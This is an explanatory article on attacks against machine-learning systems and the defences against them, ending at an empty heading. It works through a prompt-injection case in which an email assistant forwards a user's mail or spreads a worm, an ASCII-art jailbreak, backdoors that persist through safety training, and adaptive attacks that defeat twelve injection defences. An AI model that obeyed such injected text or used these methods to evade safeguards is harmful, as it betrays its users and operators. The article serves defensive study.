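# Defending machine-learning systems: why mitigations lag and what limits on scope can achieve

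## What are the weaknesses of machine-learning systems, and what counts as a defence?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a program that tells a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, a developer collects photographs of both, labels them, and uses an algorithm to derive the rule. Spam filters, face recognition, driver assistance and the large language models behind chatbots are all built this way. They share weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can craft inputs that cause errors, corrupt the training data, extract private records, or hide instructions in the material a system processes. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024, but still judged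 many known defences to be empirical and limited.

### Why there is no faulty line to correct

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In the most common form of training, the algorithm takes a labelled example, computes the model's answer, and measures the error with a loss function, L. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over many passes, this lowers the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label, f the model and n the number of examples. The developer tests the model on examples held back from training before deploying it. Large language models are first trained on text gathered from the internet, where the label is the next word or word fragment. Developers then tune them on example answers written by people and on people's ratings of the models' answers.

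No step in this procedure defines a stop sign. The weights encode whatever regularities lowered the loss, and some of these may mean nothing to people, which Vassilev and colleagues give as one explanation for why image models are easy to fool. When an ordinary program misreads a sign, an engineer can look for the faulty line and rewrite it, but a model's wrong answer comes from all its weights together. The engineer can add the misread sign to the examples and train again, but this also changes how the model handles other inputs, including ones that nobody tests.

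Reading a model's weights does not help much in finding a planted flaw. Outsiders can often audit open-source code for such flaws, but they may have no comparable way to audit a model. Cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. Developers therefore adopt many defences "because they appear to work in practice", as Vassilev and colleagues put it.

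A road-sign classifier and an email assistant illustrate the problem. The classifier takes an image from a vehicle's camera and returns one of a short list of sign types, and the heavy vehicle may brake or keep going based on the result. The assistant reads a user's private correspondence, including any text that anyone sends to the user, and can send messages itself. It is a simple agent, meaning a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools to carry out the actions the model chooses.

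### The attacks

The definitions here follow the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first edition appeared in January 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, and the second in March 2025. NIST's website lists small corrections to the second edition but no later edition.

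An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which Eykholt and colleagues defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. The attacker usually finds such an alteration by adjusting the image step by step, much as training adjusts the weights, until the model's answer changes, while keeping the adjustment within some limit of size or visibility. An attacker who has the weights can compute each step directly. An attacker without them can query the model, typically fewer than a thousand times with recent techniques, or develop the attack on a substitute model, since such attacks often transfer. Stickers are harder to design than changes to a digital image because they must work at different distances and angles and in different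 light.

Real attackers often use less mathematical methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without solving any optimisation problem.

Poisoning is tampering with training data or model weights so that the finished model misbehaves. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it update itself from its conversations; users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and the company took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Both systems kept learning after release, so outsiders could influence their training. A model that trains only once is also vulnerable if its data come from the open web. Publishers of large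 datasets often distribute their data as a list of links, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked domains and change what they serve.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. A road-sign classifier with such a flaw would classify clean signs correctly and pass its tests, but fail on any sign with the patch. The attacker needs access to both the training and the input. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in language models persisted after fine-tuning by the next developer and after further safety training.

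Privacy attacks obtain information that the model's owner meant to keep secret. The most basic is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. The attack of Yeom and colleagues does little more than compare a record's loss with the average loss on the training examples. If the training data are the records of patients with a rare disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. Other attacks recover the data themselves. For example, a language model given the opening of a memorised passage will sometimes complete it with somebody's email address or telephone number. An attacker may also try to extract a copy of the model, and a good copy makes evasion attacks easier to prepare.

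Two further attacks belong to language models. Prompt injection consists of instructions placed in content that a language model reads, which it then follows against the wishes of its user or operator. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents reach the model as a single body of text, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes as a command something that a visitor typed as data. In the case of the email assistant, the attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model processes the message with the rest, and the emails go out. A nastier version instructs the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the contact list, so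 that it spreads as a worm. The user has done nothing wrong here and is usually the victim. (NIST's term is *indirect* prompt injection, to separate it from hostile text that the user types.)

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. One example replaces a forbidden word with a picture of the word made out of keyboard characters. The model refuses the request in plain English but answers the version with the picture. This works because the model can decipher forms of text that its refusal training did not cover.

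### What a defence has to claim

Calling a model "secure" means little without saying against whom. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and a defence holds only within a particular threat model. NIST's taxonomy lists four broad goals an attacker might have, which are to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results, to extract private information or, with generative models, to misuse it. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model including its weights, to "black-box", where they can do little more than submit inputs and look at outputs. What the attacker can change depends on the setting. An attacker at the roadside might be able to change the surface of a sign but not the camera. With the email assistant, an attacker can change the text of an incoming message, which seems like a weak power,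 but any stranger has it.

The details of a threat model matter because a defence can satisfy a narrow one that no real attacker would follow. A classifier that withstands faint changes spread over a whole image may still fail when a sticker changes a small area a great deal. Withstanding both kinds of change would not show whether the classifier has a backdoor.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat, while a static attack is drawn from a fixed list. Suppose a filter in front of the email assistant deletes messages containing any of five hundred known injection phrases. It scores perfectly on a test set of those phrases. An adaptive attacker who has read about the filter can avoid them by rewording the instruction or writing it in another language. The defender needs to know how well the filter stops such new attacks, which the static test does not measure.

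Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two shares can differ greatly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts against the same target has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. An attacker can send many emails for almost nothing, so a rate of 1% per attempt does not make the assistant safe. Tampering with signs is slower and riskier, although an attacker who owns a copy of the classifier can test the changes on it first.

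Ordinary accuracy is the average share of correct answers on signs sampled roughly as they occur in the world. Security depends on the worst case, because an attacker chooses the alteration. It is measured by the largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) over every alteration δ that the threat model allows. A model can score 99.9% on ordinary signs even though nearly every one of them has some permitted alteration that would defeat it. Mud will almost never fall on a stop sign in exactly the wrong pattern, but an attacker can make that pattern with tape at a junction of their choosing.

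Vassilev, the first author of the NIST taxonomy, has published a proof, building on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails for a language model is robust against every adversarial prompt, according to the institute's announcement, *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, carried by EIN Presswire. The proof does not show how to find a prompt that defeats the guardrails or how long the search would take, so defences that make the search harder may still be useful.

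### Where a defence can sit

Vassilev and colleagues treat an AI system as more than its model. They also include the data, the training and deployment processes, and the surrounding software. Adding the circumstances in which people use the system gives four different places for a defence, though how well the individual measures work is a separate question.

| Place | Road-sign classifier | Email assistant |
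|---|---|---|
| The model | Train it on stickered signs with their correct labels | Train it to disregard instructions that arrive inside emails |
| The pipeline that builds it | Check downloaded images against the publisher's cryptographic hashes | Trace the origin of the base model and its training data |
| The software around it | Compare each reading with a map of known signs | Ask the user to approve any message to a new address |
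| The conditions of its use | Allow automated driving only on certain roads and in certain weather | Keep it off accounts that hold confidential mail |

Vehicle engineers call the conditions in the last row the operational design domain. The defences in the first two rows change the model itself, while those in the other two change only what surrounds it. An operator who buys a model from someone else may have to rely on the second kind.

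Defences also differ in how they reduce risk. Vassilev and colleagues, following NIST's risk-management framework, treat risk as a combination of the threat of an event and the severity of its outcome. Some defences make an attack less likely to succeed, such as training the assistant to disregard instructions in emails. Others limit what a successful attack can do. Asking the user to approve new addresses is one of these, because it matters when the model has already followed the attacker's instruction.

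This division does not line up with the four places. A filter that scans incoming mail belongs to the surrounding software, yet all it does is lower the odds, and attackers can target the filter as they target the model. In the other direction, a developer can strip dangerous material out of the training data. That happens in the pipeline and does nothing to prevent a jailbreak, but the jailbroken model has less to give away. (It may also become worse at recognising harmful content, as Vassilev and colleagues warn.)

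The case for limiting the impact of attacks is that attackers can keep trying. If a defence cuts the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts, and an adaptive attacker may push the rate up again. If ordinary code outside the model refuses to send mail to unapproved addresses, no wording in an email can change that. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed wherever a model reads untrusted content. They mention splitting the work among several models with different permissions, or letting the model reach untrustworthy sources only through well-defined interfaces.

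Limits on impact also have weaknesses. They can block only harms that somebody foresaw, and an approved address may belong to a colleague whose account the attacker controls. Stopping an attack already under way is also difficult. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, which found that isolating one machine may not contain a compromised agent that can reach several tools and services. The workshop also found that revoking credentials needs more attention.

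The limits also make a system less useful, though the effect differs between the two running examples. An assistant that drafts replies and leaves the user to send them is still worth having. A vehicle approaching a junction cannot put off its decision in the same way, because it has to either stop or go on, and either can be wrong. For the road-sign classifier, most of the protection against a bad reading has to come from other sources of information about the junction, or from deciding beforehand where the vehicle may drive itself.

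## How well can image classifiers and other predictive models be defended?

Most research on evasion attacks concerns image classifiers, so the evidence on defences is best there. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most of those that others examined closely failed against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. A few have held up, though only against attackers who change an image very little.

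### Defences that failed

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect such images and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used two sets of small images, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour images of ten kinds of object). They considered three attackers. The first did not know that the detector existed. The second knew the detection method but not the detector's weights, and trained a substitute to practise on. The third knew both the method and the weights.

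Grosse and colleagues built a detector by adding an eleventh class to a digit classifier and training it to put attacked images there. It caught 98.5% of the new adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner had prepared against the undefended classifier. They then ran the same attack on the defended classifier, and it succeeded every time. The only drawback for the attacker was that the average distance between the original and the altered image grew by 10%. Gong and colleagues used a separate network as their detector, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined the outputs of both networks into a single function, ran their usual attack on it, and again succeeded every time.

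Against the best-informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to set up an attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. This can easily mislead developers who test their own work, because a badly designed attack and a good defence produce the same test result.

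A related problem is that some defences make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's algorithm has no direction to follow. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that relied on hiding gradients in this way. They ran each defence normally to get the classifier's answer, but replaced the step that hid the gradient with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient.

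In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences. By then some developers were already testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues recommended designing a new attack for each new defence, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

This work takes skill and time, though software agents may come to do more of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents built on language models could break published defences. One agent broke 75% of the defences written in the style of a homework exercise but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. These early-2025 results probably understate what current models can do.

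### Adversarial training

Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training is the most widely studied. It means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

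min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ r of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and δᵢ for the alteration to image i. The expression ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and r is its limit. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to 8.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets out a simple form of the training loop, which alternates between the two halves of this formula. To attack the current model, the algorithm first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It usually repeats these steps several times. Then it updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked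 images, using the correct labels. The next attack targets the updated model, so the training examples reflect the model's current weaknesses.

The attack in the inner loop finds a bad alteration but not necessarily the worst one. Adversarial training therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, and researchers have to measure robustness by attacking the finished model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard of such measurements, described in *RobustBench*. They test models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the model's weights while others only query it. According to *RobustBench*, a large study using AutoAttack produced lower robustness figures than developers had originally published for almost all the defences tested. An early copy of the leaderboard, from late 2020, includes two defences from major conferences with accuracies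 under attack of 0.28% and 0.26%.

The table gives the most robust model that Croce and colleagues list for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
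| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

"Total length" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally trained models in the same tables score 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 76.52% on ImageNet, and both score 0% under attack. Adversarial training clearly helps, but the best ImageNet model still gets about one in five unaltered images wrong, and changes of at most 4 levels per colour value, which people would barely notice, make it fail on nearly another one in five.

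These scores come from models published in 2023 and 2024, but they were still the best on the leaderboard in 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the same three entries first for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and for ImageNet. Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. (He gives 75.28% for one CIFAR-10 model, but RobustBench's own table gives 73.10%.) A better model could exist that nobody has submitted. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an influential adversarially trained model from 2018 scored 44.04% on the early leaderboard, and the best model of late 2020 scored 65.87%. The best score rose by about eight points over the next four years.

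All of these figures depend on the strength of the attack and the size of the permitted change. In a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues measured 58% accuracy for a model under one standard attack and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four components. To limit such overestimates, they accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying and run no optimisation loop. The size of the permitted change has a larger effect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 fell from about 47% to about 11% as the permitted change grew over four settings.

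The method also takes more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step takes about as much as an ordinary training step, because both run the network forwards and then trace the gradient back through it. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three attack steps per example. Adding the weight update makes four passes where ordinary training needs one, so training takes roughly four times as much computation. With ten attack steps, it would take about eleven times as much.

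Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, which papers about them rarely make visible. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. Where he had figures for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images. The gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is imperfect because he took the normal models' scores from published sources, and their developers used different training recipes. The best normal classifier in his data reaches 91.0% on ImageNet, more than 12 points above the most robust model, but that gap also reflects other differences between the models. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

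For the road-sign classifier, losing several points of accuracy would affect every ordinary journey, while an attack might never come. Bad weather could increase the loss. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for a normal model and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training still helps on average across all the benchmark's types of image corruption. The benchmark limits also do not cover stickers, since a piece of black tape on a white letter changes the colour values by well over 100 levels.

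### Randomised smoothing

A high score under AutoAttack may drop when someone invents a better attack. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration within a stated size can change the output, so it also holds against future attacks within that size. Randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues proposed and Cohen and colleagues improved, provides such proofs even for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

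The system makes many copies of the input image and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, changing every colour value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts but still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the vote cannot change much.

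The overlap can be calculated. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the attacker's change has total length d, the probability of that answer is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), whatever the classifier does inside. This stays above one half, and the answer therefore keeps its majority, as long as d is smaller than the certified radius:

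R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.00165 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. If the change is confined to a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each value there can change by just under 5 levels. The proof is sound, but the radius is far too small to cover the change a sticker makes. It is also too small for the ImageNet benchmark's limit of 4 levels per value, which allows a change with a total length of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius.

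More noise enlarges the radius for a given p, but it also lowers p. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 127 grey levels, already hides most of the detail in a photograph. To compensate, developers can train the classifier on noisy images, or they can pass each copy through a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that obtained certified robustness with a diffusion model, without training a special classifier.

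The system also has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius grows only to about 1.91. A vehicle would have to repeat this sampling for each camera frame it certified. Some images get no certificate because no answer wins a clear majority among their noisy copies. Even a certified answer can be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable.

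### Formal verification

Formal verification seeks a proof from the network's own arithmetic, without noise or voting. The engineer chooses an image x with correct class y and a limit r on the change. Software then tries to prove that class y scores higher than every other class j for every permitted alteration:

f_y(x + δ) > f_j(x + δ) for every j ≠ y and every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r

Testing cannot establish that a classifier withstands every small change to an image, because there are too many to try. Even if the attacker may only raise each colour value by one level, lower it by one level or leave it alone, a single 224 by 224 image has 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ versions.

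A verifier can exploit the simple units that make up a network. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the set of units that output zero were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula that is easy to check, but altering the image can change that set. If k units could output either zero or a positive sum, there may be 2ᵏ combinations to consider. That is more than a billion billion for 60 units, and large image networks have far more units than that. Reluplex, an early verifier, uses a solver that can rule out many combinations together, but Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a method for small networks.

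Later verifiers such as AI2 and DeepPoly give up some precision for speed. In the simplest version, the software computes a range of possible values for each unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the second layer's, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete. But ranges lose information about how units are related. Suppose two units both pass on the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but software that tracks only ranges will compute a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this excess width builds up until the software can no longer prove that a robust network is robust. More careful methods keep track of some relations between units, but need more computation.

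Verifiers also support only some of the operations that modern networks use. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so an engineer who verifies the classifier on 10,000 photographs of signs has no proof about the next frame from the camera. The engineer must also express the permitted alterations mathematically, which is easy for "up to 4 levels per value" and very hard for "any sticker that a driver would ignore".

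### Poisoned data and backdoors

Poisoning can compromise a model before any of these protections apply. Crude poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, is the easiest kind to notice because accuracy on clean test data drops, but developers would still rather catch it before paying for training.

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. For spam filters, Nelson and colleagues proposed adding each example to the training set and excluding it if the filter's accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation with a large dataset, so later methods look for examples that lie far from the rest or form an unusual cluster. All these methods assume that poisoned examples look different from ordinary data or do visible damage. But an attacker who wants one particular image misclassified may need only a few examples, each with a plausible label. Vassilev and colleagues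 call such targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that some attacks on subgroups of the data are impossible to prevent. They therefore recommend controlling who can change the training data and recording where the data came from.

Robust training limits the influence of poisoned examples that get into the training data. One technique ignores the examples with the highest loss during training, since the model often fits mislabelled examples badly. Another, which offers a guarantee, splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for "stop sign" and 30 vote for "speed limit". Each poisoned example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. An attacker would need at least 20 to produce a tie, so 19 or fewer cannot change the answer. But each model learns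 from only 1% of the data, which tends to make it less accurate. Protection against 19 poisoned images is also weak when the dataset contains millions of images from the web.

Backdoors require different methods because a backdoored model behaves well on clean data. Some detectors, such as Activation Clustering, examine the training set. Activation Clustering runs each training image through the network and groups the images by the activity they produce in its inner layers. Images with a trigger may form a separate group because the network uses the trigger to assign them to the target class, while it classifies genuine members by other features. The method works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data.

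A buyer who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. NeuralCleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. For most classes such a pattern has to be large. If a small patch in one corner is enough for one class, that class probably has a backdoor. Xu and colleagues instead train a second model to distinguish clean classifiers from backdoored ones, but the defender must first train thousands of classifiers to use as examples. After finding a backdoor, the developer can remove the units involved or retrain the model.

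Most of these detectors were built for one type of image network and for triggers with a fixed appearance. Severi and colleagues showed that some methods for cleaning training data, including Activation Clustering, fail on malware classifiers when the attacker leaves the labels correct. Methods that look for a fixed patch are also less reliable against triggers that vary with the input or consist of ordinary objects such as sunglasses. More fundamentally, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. A network learns an attacker's rule that a yellow square means "speed limit" in the same way that it learns that an octagon means "stop". Khaddaj and colleagues could identify the poisoned examples by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but a careful attacker might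 be able to avoid meeting that condition.

### Differential privacy

Protection against membership inference has a firmer mathematical basis. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

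P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means the trained model would have been almost equally likely without the person's record, so an attacker who studies the model can learn little about whether the record was used. If the attacker starts with even odds, their confidence that it was used can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. A widely used variant allows a small probability that the bound fails.

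The noise that provides the protection also makes results less accurate. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a rare disease, and the true number is 40. One standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The published number is typically off by 1 at ε = 1, which hardly matters, but by 10 at ε = 0.1, which is a quarter of the true number.

DP-SGD, the usual method for training a model with differential privacy, applies the same idea at every step. It computes the gradient for each example separately and shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, so that no single record can change the weights very much. It then adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and updates the weights. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget ε. The loss of accuracy depends on the budget, the task and the amount of data, since the same noise matters less when more records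 contribute to the sum. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare cases, because few other records support what the model learns from them. Differential privacy restricts the memorisation of training labels, which a model sometimes needs to reach near-optimal accuracy, according to a result by Feldman that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

Organisations often respond by choosing a large ε. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula alone rules out very little. Actual leakage may be much lower, because the formula describes a worst case and mathematical analysis of these algorithms often overestimates leakage. An auditor can establish a lower bound by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and testing how easily an attacker can detect them in the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend doing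 this alongside the theoretical analysis.

Differential privacy protects individual records but little else. It does not stop an attacker from copying the model through repeated queries, and several studies found that it failed to hide general facts about the training set, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive attribute. It also does not let a person withdraw their data later. To remove a person's record, a developer can retrain the model without it, which is reliable but takes a lot of computation, or adjust the weights to approximate the same result, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

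## How well do language models resist hostile instructions?

The proofs available for image classifiers depend on a limit to what the attacker may change, such as 4 levels per colour value. Text has no comparable limit. A stranger can write anything to the email assistant, and a message that looks like ordinary office correspondence may still contain an instruction. Developers of language models therefore rely mostly on defences whose strength they can measure only by attacking them. Some 2026 models resist injected instructions far better than their predecessors did, but the evidence comes from tests, some of which use much weaker attacks than others.

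### How the defences work

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate the instructions the model should follow from the text it should only process. The email assistant's software might wrap each incoming message in tags and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last. Both methods take little effort to add and can be used with any model, but neither forces the model to treat the untrusted text as data.

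Training can make a language model more likely to resist hostile instructions. A developer collects known injections and jailbreaks, pairs each with the desired response, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. For an email assistant, one example might pair an inbox containing a hostile message with a plain summary of the inbox. This is adversarial training, but the attacks are often prepared in advance, whereas adversarial training for image models recomputes them against the current model at every step.

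A more general approach trains the model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues formalised this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). Typically the developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then any in an email or on a web page. In the training examples, these sources conflict and the desired response follows the higher-ranked one. A model that has learned this rule should be able to apply it to attacks that were not in its training, provided it recognises the source of the text and the conflict.

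Filters screen text without changing the model. One kind is a separate classifier, usually a smaller language model, that blocks any input or output that looks hostile. Making the classifier stricter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages. A filter can also be a few lines of ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks any response containing a particular password.

Some detectors depend on a trick that attackers are not supposed to know. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the data, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it is probably following instructions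 in the text instead.

### Attacks designed for each defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who had plenty of computing power and adapted their methods to each defence. Their team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, keeps the best, and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The gradient attack uses the model's weights to decide which fragments of text to replace. It is the least reliable because words, unlike the colour values in an image, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model is trained to write more of the kinds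 of text that score well. The search attack keeps a pool of promising texts and has a language model write variations on them. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, revise their text and try again.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office tasks and some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

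| Defence | What it does | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents against injections | 96% |
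| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests text with a secret key | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The search attack raised the success rate above 95% for both defenses, and from a reported 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign.

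The successful texts show why each defense failed. Prompt sandwiching draws the model's attention back to the user's request, so the attacker presented the malicious action as a step that the request required. Against models trained to resist injection, the attacker usually imitated a message from the developer. The texts that passed the classifiers often read like routine office administration, so a filter could hardly block them without also blocking real administrative messages. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON added a condition that made the injection inactive whenever the task was to write a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

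The contestants beat every challenge they faced. Nasr and colleagues compared people directly with the search attack on a subset of cases; people succeeded in 100% of them and the search attack in 69%. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because it counts a case as a success for people if any one of hundreds of contestants broke it.

These attackers also had information that an outsider who can only send an email may lack. For example, the search attack received each detector's confidence score, and the contestants could see what the agent was doing. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all, so their percentages do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but their results show that none of these twelve defences can be relied on to stop a determined attacker.

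### Attackers who keep trying

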